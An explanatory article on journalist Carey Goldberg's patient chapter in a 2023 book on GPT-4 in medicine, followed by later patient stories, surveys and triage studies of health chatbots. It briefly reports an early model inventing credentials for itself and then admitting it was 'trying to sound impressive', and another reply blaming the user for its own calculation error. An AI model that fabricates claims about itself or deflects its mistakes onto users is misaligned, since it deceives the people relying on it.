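# Carey Goldberg on patients using GPT-4 for health information

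## Carey Goldberg and the book on GPT-4 in medicine

Carey Goldberg is a journalist who has reported on health and science for more than twenty years. She co-wrote *The AI Revolution in Medicine: GPT-4 and Beyond* with Peter Lee, a research executive at Microsoft, and Isaac "Zak" Kohane, a physician and computer scientist at Harvard Medical School. The book, which Pearson published on 14 April 2023, is about what OpenAI's GPT-4 model could do in clinics, hospitals and laboratories. Goldberg wrote the chapter on patients. She argues that many people will take their medical questions to such a model, and that it can help them greatly despite its errors.

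### A reporter among academics

Goldberg covered foreign news before she covered medicine. She was reporting from Moscow for the Associated Press and the Los Angeles Times when the Soviet Union collapsed, according to The Trebuchet's *Carey Goldberg*, and then joined The New York Times, where she became Boston bureau chief. She moved into science and medicine through a year-long science journalism fellowship at MIT. From 2002 she covered health and science for The Boston Globe and for the public radio station WBUR, where she hosted a section called CommonHealth. She became Boston bureau chief for Bloomberg News in early 2021 and left in late 2022 to write only about science and medicine.

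The book began with Lee. In the late summer of 2022, Kevin Scott, Microsoft's chief technology officer, and Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told him about an unreleased model code-named Davinci3. They wanted to know what it would mean for healthcare. Lee decided he did not know enough medicine to answer, so he called Kohane, who had worked on medical AI for decades and had heard big promises before. Kohane doubted Lee's account until he tried the model himself.

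Both men expected to write badly. Kohane suggested bringing in Goldberg, the three recalled in a 2025 Microsoft Research podcast. She had known him for about 25 years and relied on him for a skeptical view of scientific hype. When others told her that the Human Genome Project would change everything, he had told her to expect ten years of bad news first. So when he called at seven one morning, just after she had quit Bloomberg, and was "just beside himself" after trying Davinci3, she concluded that something serious was going on.

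Lee has given two slightly different accounts of the book's timing, though in both the work took a matter of months. At an event at Harvard's Countway Library in May 2023, he said that the three had already started writing when OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and that they felt they had to finish at once. In 2025 he said the idea for the book came after ChatGPT's release, but added that he could not really remember.

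At the Countway event, Goldberg said that one of her two jobs on the book was to "deprogram Zak and Peter from their academic writing habits", which meant telling them to "dare to be sexy" and cutting whole paragraphs and pages. Kohane also remembered hearing "enough throat clearing". Lee later said that Goldberg went through every page and wanted each one to give the reader a reason to turn it.

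Her other job was to speak for the general public and the patient. She said she could do that because she had neither an MD nor a PhD and had been doing it for years as a reporter. For a time she also lacked access to the model, as patients did, while Lee and Kohane had it. Shaywitz (2023), in *New Book Contemplates How Generative AI Will Serve Man*, quotes her on the "everypatient" impatience this caused. She wanted the model even though she knew it made things up.

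Goldberg's background somewhat weakens her claim to stand for every patient. She has reported on health for two decades and has known a Harvard department head for most of her career, so she has more help with a puzzling test result than most people do. In 2025 she raised the same objection about Dave deBronkart, a cancer survivor and patient advocate who goes by "e-Patient Dave", saying that he was fabulous and super smart and therefore not a typical patient. DeBronkart's *The AI Revolution in Medicine* (2023) had listed her as the "patient / journalist" of the trio. Like most patients, though, she isn't interested in how the technology works. Lee spent much of the book on why GPT-4 works at all, but Goldberg said at Countway that from the patient's point of view "we don't care".

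### What GPT-4 was, and why early access mattered

GPT-4 is a large language model, a program trained on vast amounts of text that answers questions in ordinary language. A chatbot such as ChatGPT is a conversational service that runs on such a model. The model works by repeatedly predicting the next word, and Lee admits in the book that nobody could tell him how that produces everything he saw GPT-4 do.

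In *First Contact*, the book's opening chapter, Lee uses a conversation about diabetes to show what was new about GPT-4. He typed "What is metformin?" and got a short description of the drug. He then asked whether anyone with type 2 diabetes could take "it". GPT-4 took "it" to mean metformin, replied that people with severe kidney or liver problems should not take the drug, and recommended asking a healthcare provider. A search engine would have returned a page of links, and the voice assistants of the time tended to lose track of what "it" meant. GPT-4 had no specialised medical training, but it answered more than 90 per cent of the questions correctly when the authors gave it a full set from the US Medical Licensing Examination, which American doctors must pass to practise.

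An early version of the same conversation, with Davinci3, produced the book's first example of a hallucination, a false statement that a model makes up and presents as fact. When Lee asked how it had learned so much about metformin, the reply claimed a master's degree in public health and a family history of diabetes. When he objected, the next reply was that it had been "trying to sound impressive". By the public release, the same question brought an accurate answer about training data, with a cutoff date of September 2021, but Lee warned that fabrication remained a real possibility. Lee, Bubeck and Petro (2023) explain in *Benefits, Limits, and Risks of GPT-4 as an AI Chatbot for Medicine* that this matters more in medicine than elsewhere because the errors can be subtle and the chatbot's wording can be convincing enough that the person asking believes them.

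The usual safeguard is to keep a human in the loop, meaning that a person checks a model's output before anyone acts on it. In the book, Kohane rules out any use of GPT-4 in medical settings without direct human supervision. In a hospital, the supervisor is a doctor or nurse. Goldberg warns in her chapter about use at home, where the supervisor is the patient.

Lee had more than six months with GPT-4 before its release, when almost nobody outside OpenAI and Microsoft could try it. This early access let Lee and his co-authors publish a book for doctors and patients within weeks of those readers first getting the model. Greenspun (2023), in *New book on ChatGPT in medicine*, notes that Lee's epilogue gives 16 March 2023 as the date of completion, two days after OpenAI released GPT-4. The book therefore had no record of how patients fared with the model, because patients had not had access to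 it. Lee acknowledged in 2025 that "we had to speculate".

Goldberg and her co-authors had transcripts instead. They typed in questions and cases and printed the replies, which they say they often shortened but never altered. Goldberg said at Countway that her co-authors, for all their computer science, were mostly "throwing stuff at GPT-4 and seeing what it does", which anyone can do. This method is good for showing that a model can do something, but it doesn't show how often the model gets it right or what an anxious person without medical training would type.

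The model also changed while they wrote. Davinci3's replies were argumentative and scolding, and OpenAI's further training made them politer, so some chapters draw on the older version and some on the newer. In their opening note, they call the book a work in progress and expect its dialogues to be out of date within weeks. By late 2026, newer models from OpenAI and its competitors had long since surpassed GPT-4.

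### Which parts are hers

Smith (2023) observes in *Book Review* that the three authors divided the book by expertise. Lee wrote the opening chapter, the epilogue, and the chapters on whether GPT-4 understands anything, on its mathematics and logic, and on paperwork. Kohane wrote "Trust but Verify", on how one might test such a model for clinical use, and "Smarter Science", on research. Goldberg wrote Chapter 5, "The AI-Augmented Patient". She and Kohane made up the story in the prologue, in which a young hospital doctor consults GPT-4 on her phone while a patient crashes. They label it as fiction and add that no hospital had yet adopted the model widely. Goldberg joked in 2025 that the authors "totally punted to the AI" on regulation.

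Goldberg edited every page and so shaped the prose throughout, but not all of the book's claims come from her. The judgement that GPT-4 has something like common sense is Lee's, and the admiration for its clinical reasoning comes largely from Kohane, who tried it on difficult cases of his own. Kohane also had a different reader in mind. He told the Countway audience that patients would use these models whether or not the medical establishment adopted them, and that he therefore wanted above all to reach doctors, so that they could lead.

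### The plan of "The AI-Augmented Patient"

Goldberg's chapter takes up 24 of the book's about 280 pages. O'Reilly's *The AI Revolution in Medicine* lists the chapter's five subheadings as "The Have-Nots", "The new triad", "Informed choices", "Better wellness" and "Therapeutic AI?".

Lee's later summary of the book's case for patients, in Microsoft Research's *Empowering patients and healthcare consumers in the age of generative AI*, closely matches the first three headings. GPT-4 could be a lifeline for people who cannot easily get care. It could join the doctor and patient as a third member of the care team, a relationship the book calls the triad. It could also be a research partner for people trying to understand their choices of doctor and treatment. The heading "Better wellness" matches the publisher's promise of help with changing behaviour. Only the last heading, on therapy, has a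 question mark.

Putting the have-nots first matters because the alternative to GPT-4 for someone without a doctor is a web search or nothing, so a model that is sometimes wrong may still be an improvement. For someone with a good doctor, the model has to add something to care that already works, and its mistakes matter more. Evidence that supports patient use in one group therefore does not settle the question for the other.

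Goldberg argues that GPT-4 is so good at finding and explaining medical knowledge that the public will want to use it for that "a lot". It will make mistakes, but patients will accept them because of what they gain. Medicine will therefore have very little say in whether patients use it, though it can still influence how they do.

She bases the prediction on search habits. About three-quarters of American adults look for health information online, according to surveys she cites, and by some counts only pornography draws more searches than health. She expected a "massive migration" from WebMD, a popular health website, to models that let people go back and forth for as long as they like and can take in their personal medical details. These figures are good evidence that people want medical information, but not that a chatbot's answers make them healthier, and nobody had evidence of that for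 GPT-4 in March 2023. The forecast has held up reasonably well. In 2025 Kohane said that people with an actual health problem were now using AI routinely, and Goldberg agreed but complained that nobody was tracking the results.

She argued for access with safeguards. In a passage that Shaywitz quotes and credits to her and Kohane, they ask for "guardrails to keep patients as safe as possible" but call this a "tricky balance", since the same guardrails could keep the model from people who would benefit.

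### The interests behind the book

Microsoft and OpenAI are partners, and both assigned Lee to study GPT-4 in medicine. Altman wrote the foreword. The cover also credits Sébastien Bubeck, another Microsoft researcher, and carries praise from Bill Gates, Microsoft's co-founder. Lee told the Countway audience that Microsoft's public relations staff had hated the idea, and that he had worried early on that people would take the book for "sales for Microsoft technologies". Hiring what he called a real journalist was partly a response to that concern.

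The other part was a formal statement in the book's opening note, where Lee, Goldberg and Kohane say that Harvard Medical School, Microsoft and OpenAI had no editorial control. Goldberg repeated the point about Microsoft at Countway. The text supports their statement to a fair degree, because it includes failures that an advertiser would probably leave out. In one, Kohane asked GPT-4 for the correlation between a patient's salt intake and his blood pressure. It gave 0.88 instead of the correct 0.97, and when he questioned this, the reply suggested that he might have entered the data incorrectly.

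A company can shape a book without editorial control, though. Scott and Altman decided who could use the model before its release. Several of the people Goldberg quotes also worked for Microsoft: Scott, AI specialist Karmel Allison, and health-equity expert Jim Weinstein. Weinstein says in Goldberg's chapter that GPT-4 could help the 100 million Americans on Medicaid, the public insurance for people on low incomes, and cut unnecessary cost. That doesn't make them wrong, but they were describing the benefits of a product their employer had a stake in, when hardly any outsiders could check their claims.

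Some of the early reviewers also had ties to the book's authors. Shaywitz lectured in Kohane's department and moderated the Countway event. Greenspun disclosed that he was friends with two of the authors, but he disputed Weinstein's forecast, guessing that GPT-4's cautious answers would send more people to the doctor and raise costs.

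## Understanding a diagnosis, preparing for a visit and coping without a doctor

American patients can often read a test result before a doctor has discussed it with them. The federal 21st Century Cures Act requires health systems to give patients free electronic access to their records, and a scan report can reach an online portal within hours. But radiologists write these reports for other doctors, and the appointment to explain the results may be weeks away. Explaining such documents is the simplest of the uses Goldberg had in mind for GPT-4.

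### Explaining reports, instructions and bills

*Patients and Caregivers Leveraging AI to Improve Their Health Care Journey* (Schoening and Cotliar, 2026) describes how one family used ChatGPT. The patient was the husband of Mary Beth Schoening, a patient advocate. Within a few weeks, he went from finishing a three-day golf tournament to crawling up the stairs to bed. An MRI report on his back arrived through the patient portal, and neither of them could understand it.

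She removed his name, pasted the text into ChatGPT and typed, "Translate this MRI report into a language that a patient could understand." She also asked for the possible diagnoses, their treatments and the kinds of specialist who provide them. From the answers she learned that her husband would probably need neurosurgery. Until then she hadn't known what kind of doctor to look for. Later she asked about two possible operations, a laminectomy (which removes bone from the back of a vertebra) and a spinal fusion (which joins vertebrae together), along with their risks and recovery times.

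Translating the report was the safest of these requests because Schoening could check the translation against the original line by line. When she asked about diagnoses and treatments, the model had to add medical knowledge that wasn't in the report, and she had nothing at hand to check it against.

The news made her cry on and off for two days, but she was glad to have learned it at home because she thought she would have been too shocked in the surgeon's office to take much in. A study the paper cites gives some support for this. In it, 44 neurosurgery patients remembered on average only a quarter of what the surgeon had told them the day before. If the explanation had been wrong, however, she would have gone through the same two days of distress needlessly.

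A patient can also ask for a different language or an easier reading level, and ask again about anything still unclear. Goldberg said in the May 2025 Microsoft Research podcast that discharge instructions could now be "instantly beautifully translated" into a patient's native language, and guessed that this was happening a lot without anyone noticing. Hugo Campos, a patient advocate with an inherited heart condition, reports in *Generative AI as Third Agent* (Campos, Wolfe and colleagues, 2025) that he uses chatbots to summarise medical notes for relatives who are not fluent in English. According to the paper, patients and families also use chatbots on consent forms and insurers' letters.

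According to OpenAI's *AI as a Healthcare Ally* (2026), people send ChatGPT 1.6 to 1.9 million messages a week about health insurance, including questions about plans, bills and claims. OpenAI describes one user, Rich Kaplan, a Seattle man with a rare clotting disease whose insurer had refused to pay for a therapy his clinician recommended. He had ChatGPT find trials and case reports and write a cited review of them, which he used in an appeal that he won through arbitration.

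Roxana Daneshjou, a dermatologist at Stanford, found a mistake in the Tylenol dose on a summary written after a medical visit. She then gave ChatGPT the whole summary and asked whether there were any mistakes, and it identified the dose. She already knew about the error, so this was mainly a test of the model. After hearing the story on the podcast, Goldberg said she would advise any loved one to keep using AI to check on their care.

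### Preparing for the visit

Goldberg's best-known examples of preparation come from "When Patients Take AI into Their Own Hands", a column she wrote in spring 2024 for NEJM AI, a journal that Kohane edits. In the column, she imagined a hospital that invites its patients to use AI and suggests ways to do so. In *Exploring*, e-Patient Dave (2024) quotes her on two men and adds the prompts they used.

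One of them, Campos, has hypertrophic cardiomyopathy, a thickening of the heart muscle that can be fatal. He asked GPT-4 and Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, to compare two blood pressure drugs, verapamil and diltiazem, by their inotropic and chronotropic effects (how much each changes the force and rate of the heartbeat). Goldberg wrote that the analysis was more detailed than a doctor would probably have had time for. When deBronkart raised the danger of hallucinations, Campos laughed and said he didn't ask the model for answers: "I use it to help me think."

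The other man, whom deBronkart calls DJ, is 75 and has unstable blood pressure. He wanted a wearable monitor that takes readings all day, since a single reading in a clinic can miss large swings. The physician's assistant he had seen didn't know about such monitors. DJ wrote a long prompt in the style of a clinician describing "my patient". He included his diagnoses, his history of falls and the dose of each blood pressure drug, and asked for a reply good enough to submit to JAMA, a leading medical journal.

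In most of that prompt, DJ asked which drugs to add or change and how to time the doses, and he mentioned the monitor only in passing. He had already fallen three times when his blood pressure dropped, so acting on the reply alone would have been risky. Instead, he asked for journal references, checked each one in case the model had invented it, and took a printout to his next appointment. Goldberg reports that DJ persuaded his doctor to agree to the monitor.

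Schoening collected material from two portals and her own notes, removed the identifying details and had ChatGPT reduce it to one page showing how fast her husband's symptoms had progressed. The page went to his primary care doctor, two physical therapists, the insurer, a hospital nurse who handled scheduling, and the surgeon, who wanted to review the case before agreeing to a consultation. She then asked ChatGPT for questions to put to the surgeon, added her own about travel, walking and golf, and ranked them in case time ran out. She is confident that the page brought the operation forward. That is plausible in a city where the average wait for a physician is 65 days, but she had no second case to compare it with.

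Goldberg thinks doctors should stop treating such patients like the ones who used to arrive with a Google search. In the podcast's final episode, Microsoft Research's *Coauthor roundtable* (August 2025), she called going back and forth with GPT-4 "miles better" than digging through search results. Lee asked whether she took ChatGPT's advice to her own doctor. "I haven't needed to yet," she said, "but I certainly would." Her comparison is therefore based on what she has seen other people do.

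Kohane was less sure that preparation would help much during the visit. A doctor who must see a fixed number of patients an hour has little time for a patient's list, he said, and doctors learn ways of deflecting such conversations. Goldberg's column outlines an answer in which medicine would monitor these do-it-yourself methods and build them into formal advice, according to This Week Health's *Patient Portal*.

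A few doctors already recommend AI to patients for specific tasks. Nina Suda, an endocrinologist quoted in Columbia University's *Paging ‘Dr. ChatGPT’*, has recommended that some of her patients with type 1 diabetes photograph their meals and let AI help count the carbohydrates so they can work out their insulin doses. But some advocates value patients' use of AI because no institution controls it. *Critical AI Health Literacy as Liberation Technology*, a commentary that cites Goldberg's later work, praises it for letting people pursue questions that institutions might discourage or overlook. People who use AI this way might not welcome a hospital's list of approved prompts.

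### When there is no doctor to see

The book's largest claim for patients concerns people who have no doctor to see. It quotes Greg Moore, a neuroradiologist and colleague of Lee's, as saying that half the planet has no healthcare, although people overwhelmingly have mobile phones. Goldberg infers, in her 2025 restatement, that a phone could connect those people to the world's medical knowledge and that this "could certainly do some good". That claim is modest, since a phone can't examine anyone, run a blood test or supply a drug, and the good it does depends on how much of the care people lack is information.

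Information made the difference in one of OpenAI's stories, which the company picked to promote its product. Ayrin Santoso, a tax professional in San Francisco, described her mother's sudden loss of vision to ChatGPT. The family in Indonesia had put it down to fatigue, but the reply warned of dangerously high blood pressure and a possible stroke. Her mother measured her blood pressure and went to hospital because of the reading. She has since recovered 95 per cent of the vision in the affected eye. A hospital was available to her, but the family had not realised that she needed it.

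Long waits create a similar problem in rich countries. When Campos's elderly father developed a severe itchy rash, the first available dermatology appointment was months away. Campos gave several chatbots his father's clinic notes, blood results and photographs of the rash. They offered possible diagnoses and pointed to a link with his father's existing kidney disease. Campos used their suggestions to make a plan of dietary changes, fewer and cooler showers, fragrance-free moisturiser and a steroid cream. He had the plan translated into Portuguese so that his father could take part in the decision.

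The rash improved significantly within ten days and had mostly cleared by the appointment. Campos changed several things at once, so nobody can tell which helped, or whether the rash would have faded anyway. He also checked the suggestions by email with medical professionals, which someone with no doctor at all could not do.

### The nurse with hand pain

At Countway Library, Goldberg told a story she had heard the day before from a physician at Massachusetts General Hospital. A nurse had suffered severe hand pain for about eight weeks. Her primary care doctor had sent her to an orthopaedic specialist and a rheumatologist, but she was still in pain.

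In frustration, she typed her own clinical data into a chatbot, either ChatGPT or GPT-4. It returned a differential diagnosis, a list of possible causes that a doctor works through to find the right one. One possible cause was medication, and the chatbot listed drugs that can produce such pain, including one she was taking. She stopped taking it and the pain went away.

Drug safety specialists call this step a dechallenge, which means stopping a suspected drug to see whether the symptom goes away. The result is evidence because the pain could have continued, which would have ruled the drug out. But it is weaker evidence than it looks, because pain that has lasted eight weeks may be about to end anyway, and people in pain tend to try several remedies at once. Taking the drug again to see whether the pain came back would have been a stronger test, though this is not always safe.

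Goldberg did not name the drug, which matters because some drugs are dangerous to stop suddenly. A heart patient who abruptly stops taking a beta blocker can have chest pain or even a heart attack. Long-term steroid tablets suppress the body's cortisol production, so blood pressure can collapse when someone stops them suddenly. Stopping an epilepsy drug can bring on seizures. Even when a drug has no withdrawal effects, the condition it was controlling can return.

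A nurse probably knows much of this or knows whom to ask. Most patients would do better to take the list to a pharmacist or the doctor who prescribed the drug, and ask whether they can stop taking the drug, reduce the dose slowly or switch to another. They would still benefit from the chatbot's idea.

Goldberg said it wasn't clear why the other physicians had missed the cause. Shaywitz suggested the model had time to go through every possibility.

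### Why the successes are hard to weigh

The nurse's story shows that a chatbot can suggest a useful idea that several doctors have missed. Like the book's transcripts, it doesn't show how often this happens. In the August podcast, Goldberg cited an interview in which Mustafa Suleyman, the head of Microsoft's AI division, was asked about 50 million medical queries a day to the company's Copilot and Bing. If only one query in a million led to a remarkable rescue, there would be 50 such stories every day, and they would not show how the other 49,999,950 queries turned out.

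People are also less likely to tell stories about failures. A person who follows bad advice may never find out it was bad, or may be too embarrassed to mention it. Goldberg has written about a man who saved his dog, Sassy, with GPT-4's help, but owners whose dogs died after a poor suggestion have little reason to post about it. Some failures are discovered because the patient asks a doctor before acting. In *Playing with Fire*, a post on the Johns Hopkins medical school blog Biomedical Odyssey, a patient whose cholesterol is only slightly high holds out a phone and asks, "Do I need this?" The chatbot had raised the possibility of apheresis, a procedure that removes cholesterol from the blood and that doctors generally reserve for rare, severe conditions.

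The people in the success stories also tend to know a lot, and include a nurse and two experienced patient advocates. The people in Kohane's own example were even more expert. When his former student Atul Butte, a professor at the University of California, San Francisco, was diagnosed with a rare tumour, Butte's wife, who has a PhD in biology, sent Kohane the list of mutations. Kohane gave them to GPT-4 and asked about treatment. The reply suggested that the diagnosis might be wrong, because those mutations were not typical of that tumour. The diagnosis was wrong, and Butte's doctors changed the treatment. Few patients could have supplied that list or understood why the reply mattered. DJ is a partial exception, because he has no medical training but had taught himself the vocabulary.

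### Goldberg's second thoughts

In May 2025 Goldberg still thought AI had enormous potential to improve everybody's health, but she told her co-authors that the lack of visible efforts to help ordinary patients use it was "by far the most frustrating thing" to her. She hadn't seen companies offering good AI products to consumers, although she was sure there was a market. She knew of no academic project that tracked how the public was using chatbots and with what results, only deBronkart's blog and hashtag. She wanted a service where patients could load their whole medical record without worrying about privacy, but could not find one. She also thought AI was probably making inequality worse, because "only the more connected, you know, better off people" used it for their health.

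Kohane partly disagreed. He said the sick people who already used chatbots routinely did so because medicine was failing them. Boston's largest healthcare system had closed its primary care practices to new patients, and even doctors training at Massachusetts General Hospital could not find a primary care doctor. People facing a six-month wait were sending chatbots photographs of rashes or asking how to tell whether they had flu. He saw the same thing in Britain and France. His account fits Goldberg's prediction, but it attributes wide use to bad care as much as to good technology, which is a less cheerful reason than hers.

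In the August finale, Goldberg said she still saw little use of AI among the half of humanity without decent care, as Bill Gates had also said on Microsoft Research's podcast. She said such use had been one of the brightest hopes in the book. She was surprised to hear so few stories of any kind, including bad ones, and wondered which institution would collect them. Kohane suggested that she write a book about them herself.

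### What the 2026 figures add

KFF (2026), a health policy research organisation, surveyed 1,343 US adults in February and March and found that 32 per cent had asked AI about their physical or mental health in the past year. In the same period, 68 per cent had used a search engine and 80 per cent had asked a health professional. The "massive migration" that Goldberg expected is therefore well under way but far from complete, although many search engines now put an AI-written summary above their results. About a fifth of all adults had used AI to explain a test result or diagnosis, and 16 per cent to help decide whether to seek care. A second KFF poll (2026) found that 29 per cent used AI for health at least monthly, up from 17 per cent two years earlier.

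OpenAI's figures are larger and should be treated with more caution. In January 2026 it reported that more than 40 million people a day asked ChatGPT about healthcare, and Pulse 2.0's *OpenAI Launches Health In ChatGPT* later gave the company's figure as more than 300 million people a week. OpenAI's own survey found that three in five American adults had used AI for health in the past three months, almost twice the share KFF found for a whole year. KFF's figure is the better guide because KFF drew mostly on a randomly recruited panel and doesn't sell a chatbot.

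OpenAI also reports that seven in ten health conversations in the US take place outside clinic hours, which it defines as 8 am to 5 pm. Those nine hours make up less than 40 per cent of the day, so more than 60 per cent of conversations would fall outside them even if they were spread evenly around the clock. People's stated reasons are better evidence of need. The Star's *Why many Americans are turning to AI for health advice* (2026) describes a Gallup survey in which about four in ten wanted help outside normal hours, three in ten didn't want to pay for a visit, and two in ten had felt ignored or dismissed by a provider. In KFF's March poll, a third of users with household incomes below $40,000 said the cost of seeing a provider was a major reason.

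The evidence on Goldberg's worry about inequality is mixed. KFF found no difference between insured and uninsured people in using AI for physical health, but uninsured people were twice as likely to use it for mental health. KFF's second poll is inconsistent on income and education. According to its summary, use is more common among people with higher incomes or more education, but in its detailed findings use is about three in ten across the groups. Any gap in use is small, but some groups could still benefit much more than others. Campos and colleagues point out that patients need English, numeracy and some medical knowledge to get good answers, and that those who can pay get models that can take in more of their records at once. All of these polls are American, so they don't cover the half of the planet that Moore had in mind.

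They also don't record what happened to people's health. In the March poll, 58 per cent of those who had asked AI about a physical problem said they later saw a doctor or other provider about it. Among adults under 30, about one in five had asked AI about their physical health and then not followed up. The poll can't show which of these people avoided a pointless visit and which missed a necessary one. Goldberg's complaint that nobody was tracking the pros and cons still largely stands.

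Her wish for a place to put a whole medical record is now closer to being met. In January 2026 OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health to a small group from a waitlist. According to OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Health*, users can connect their medical records through the company b.well, along with data from Apple Health and other apps, so that answers draw on their own information. Fierce Healthcare's *OpenAI makes Health in ChatGPT widely available, moving deeper into consumer health* reports that it supports records from hospital systems connected to Epic and Oracle Health, two suppliers of record software. eWeek's *OpenAI Makes ChatGPT Health Available to US Adults on Web and iOS* (2026) reports that by late July OpenAI was offering it to all eligible US adults, including those on the free plan, and had moved it into ordinary conversations.

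Goldberg had asked for this "without worrying about any privacy", but the product falls short of that. OpenAI excludes health conversations from model training by default and lets users withdraw access to their records. But Fortune's *OpenAI launches ChatGPT Health in a push to become a hub* (2026) notes that HIPAA, the US law that protects medical records held by doctors and insurers, does not cover consumer health apps. In KFF's March poll, 77 per cent of adults were concerned about the privacy of medical information given to AI tools. Even so, 41 per cent of those who had used AI for health had uploaded test results, doctors' notes or similar material, and most of those who had uploaded it said they were concerned about its privacy.

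## Checking the answer when the patient is not a doctor

Goldberg accepts in her chapter that keeping a human in the loop looks like the solution in healthcare settings, at least for now. But she adds that years of "Dr. Google" and false claims about COVID have shown that "it matters which humans are in the loop". Lee read this passage aloud on Microsoft Research's podcast.

Greenspun drew the opposite lesson from the pandemic. He thought officials with good credentials had made bad decisions because of groupthink, which a computer program would not be prone to. Experts can be wrong, but Goldberg's warning is that the person reading an answer may not know enough to notice a mistake.

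### What a layperson may not notice

Roxana Daneshjou found a wrong Tylenol dose on a summary written after her child's hospital visit, according to Microsoft. She recognised the error because she is a physician. A parent without her training would have had little reason to ask ChatGPT about the dose, because the document came from the hospital. A parent who did ask would have had conflicting advice from the hospital and the chatbot, and would have needed a pharmacist to resolve it.

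Daneshjou thinks models are most useful where people can easily verify the facts. In Microsoft Research's *Laws, norms, and ethics for AI in health*, she describes teaching her nurse to write letters to insurers with a model. The nurse gives the model the points to make, then checks that the letter contains them. Someone asking about an unfamiliar symptom can't check the answer this way, because they don't know what a good answer should contain.

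Omissions are especially hard to notice. Axios' *We're already in the Doctor AI era* (2026) describes how a reporter's family used ChatGPT to follow her mother's tests during a serious illness. Some biopsies came back negative for AL amyloidosis, a disease in which abnormal protein builds up in the organs. The reporter's husband thinks ChatGPT didn't adequately warn them that her mother could still have the disease. She did have it, and the diagnosis arrived the day after she died.

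Goldberg gave early examples of errors in a Boston Globe opinion article in April 2023, although its headline called the hype about AI in medicine "warranted". A model had invented a patient's weight, and a chatbot had missed an ectopic pregnancy, which develops outside the womb and can cause fatal bleeding. She also reported that Stanford researchers had rated 93 per cent of answers as safe, and she advised readers always to verify what they were told.

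A patient can easily correct an invented weight, but can't notice the absence of a diagnosis they have never heard of. The Stanford figure is also less reassuring than it sounds. If 7 per cent of answers fall outside the safe group and the errors are independent, someone who asks ten questions has about an even chance of getting at least one such answer.

### When members of the public ask the questions

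A patient also has to know what to tell the model. A team led from the University of Oxford tested this in an experiment that Lin summarises in *Artificial Intelligence Health Tools for the General Public Fall Short*. The team gave 1,298 adults in the United Kingdom medical scenarios from a set of ten and randomly assigned each person to use either one of three chatbots or their usual source, typically a search engine. The researchers themselves also entered the full text of each scenario into the chatbots.

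Given the full text of the scenarios, the chatbots identified 95 per cent of the conditions and recommended the right course of action 56 per cent of the time. When participants described the scenarios in their own words, the figures fell to 34 and 44 per cent, no better than for the group using their usual sources. Participants often left out information the chatbot needed, and small changes in wording could produce very different advice.

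The chatbots were GPT-4o, Llama 3 and Command R+, all released in 2024. When they had the facts, they already got 95 per cent of diagnoses right, so more medical knowledge alone would not have helped much. They needed to get those facts from the person. Bob Wachter, who chairs the department of medicine at the University of California, San Francisco, told Axios that when a patient mentions a headache he asks to hear more, and that chatbots don't naturally do this.

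The participants worked from written cases. People who are really ill know more about their own symptoms and care more about the outcome, but nobody has written out the relevant details for them. The experiment also didn't test using a chatbot to explain a scan report, where the patient can paste in the whole text. Still, its findings count against Goldberg's expectation that chatbots would greatly improve on web searches, at least for people trying to work out what is wrong with them.

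### The test of ChatGPT Health

In *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*, Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues (2026) tested OpenAI's health product on triage, which means deciding how urgently a problem needs care. The test didn't involve lay users. Over three days in January 2026, they gave the product, then running on gpt-5-mini thinking, 60 cases written by clinicians. The cases covered 30 medical situations, each with and without measurements such as blood results. Each case had 16 versions, which varied the patient's race and gender, whether the message played down the symptoms, and whether the patient faced an obstacle to getting care.

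Three physicians had independently judged how urgent each case was. The prompt required ChatGPT Health to choose one of four letters, from A for monitoring at home to D for going to the emergency room now, even if it would normally ask a question first.

In the cases with a single correct answer, ChatGPT Health recommended too little urgency for 52 per cent of emergencies and too much for 65 per cent of problems that could safely be monitored at home. Mount Sinai's *Research Identifies Blind Spots in AI Medical Triage* (2026), the announcement from the team's own institution, emphasised the missed emergencies. But the 52 per cent comes from 64 answers about just two situations, a worsening asthma attack and diabetic ketoacidosis (a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood). Of those answers, 33 recommended too little urgency, and 28 of the 33 were about asthma. The team also tested four textbook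 emergencies, including stroke and severe allergic reaction, and ChatGPT Health got all 128 answers right. Across all six situations, it missed about one emergency in six.

The missed asthma cases show that a patient could check every reassuring detail and still miss the danger. In one reply, the reassuring details were that the patient could still talk in full sentences and wasn't using extra muscles to breathe. Both were true, but the same message included a raised carbon dioxide level, which together with the patient's other readings pointed to impending respiratory failure.

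ChatGPT Health is supposed to show an alert for a suicide and crisis line when someone is at risk. In one case of suicidal thoughts, the alert appeared in all 16 versions without test results and in none of the 16 with them, which is hard to explain. In borderline cases, the recommendation shifted in 13 per cent of answers when the symptoms were played down, compared with 3 per cent otherwise.

In *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* (2026), Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues repeated part of the test on six models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6. With the original prompts, 82 per cent of the models' answers were acceptable, compared with 80 per cent of ChatGPT Health's on the same cases. On the asthma and ketoacidosis cases, the models missed the emergency in 17 per cent of answers. They missed it in 50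 per cent when they answered patient-style messages in ordinary prose, but in 21 per cent when they answered the same messages with a single letter.

Much of that difference came from the scoring. In the prose answers that counted as misses, the models typically told the patient to get medical help the same day and explained when to go straight to the emergency room. This was scored as advice to see a doctor within 24 to 48 hours. The physician who reviewed a sample of answers also doubted that the asthma case clearly required an emergency room. The 52 per cent figure is therefore a poor estimate of how often chatbots miss emergencies in daily use.

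The prose answers still left the patient with a lot to work out. About 60 per cent made the advice depend on something the model didn't know, such as a blood sugar reading. That is sensible if the patient has a meter and understands the result. Only 37 per cent asked the patient a direct question.

Karan Singhal, who leads OpenAI's health AI team, told Axios in March 2026 that the company's latest GPT-5 models correctly refer nearly 99 per cent of emergencies. That is a large improvement in the model's own judgement. He also said that real conversations allow follow-up questions, but participants in the Oxford-led study could ask them too and still did no better than people using a search engine. Repeating that experiment with newer models would show whether they are better at getting the facts from a layperson.

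### How a patient can verify

Following up the references is the most obvious check, and DJ did it before taking his printout to the doctor. It catches invented sources, but a real source may not support the claim. DeVerna, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Opportunities and Risks of Generative AI through the Health Information Journey*, describe how one of them searched for a gallstone diet and got an AI-written summary. It cited a Mayo Clinic article on a diet that would supposedly get rid of the stones. The article was real, but he had to read it to find that it described the remedy as ineffective and risky.

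Even a true statement can be dangerous in the wrong context. *A Case of Bromism Influenced by Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) describes a 60-year-old man who wanted to remove chloride from his diet. After consulting ChatGPT, he replaced table salt with sodium bromide for three months. He arrived at an emergency department convinced that his neighbour was poisoning him, developed hallucinations and spent three weeks in hospital. His blood contained 1,700 milligrams of bromide per litre, compared with a normal maximum of 7.3.

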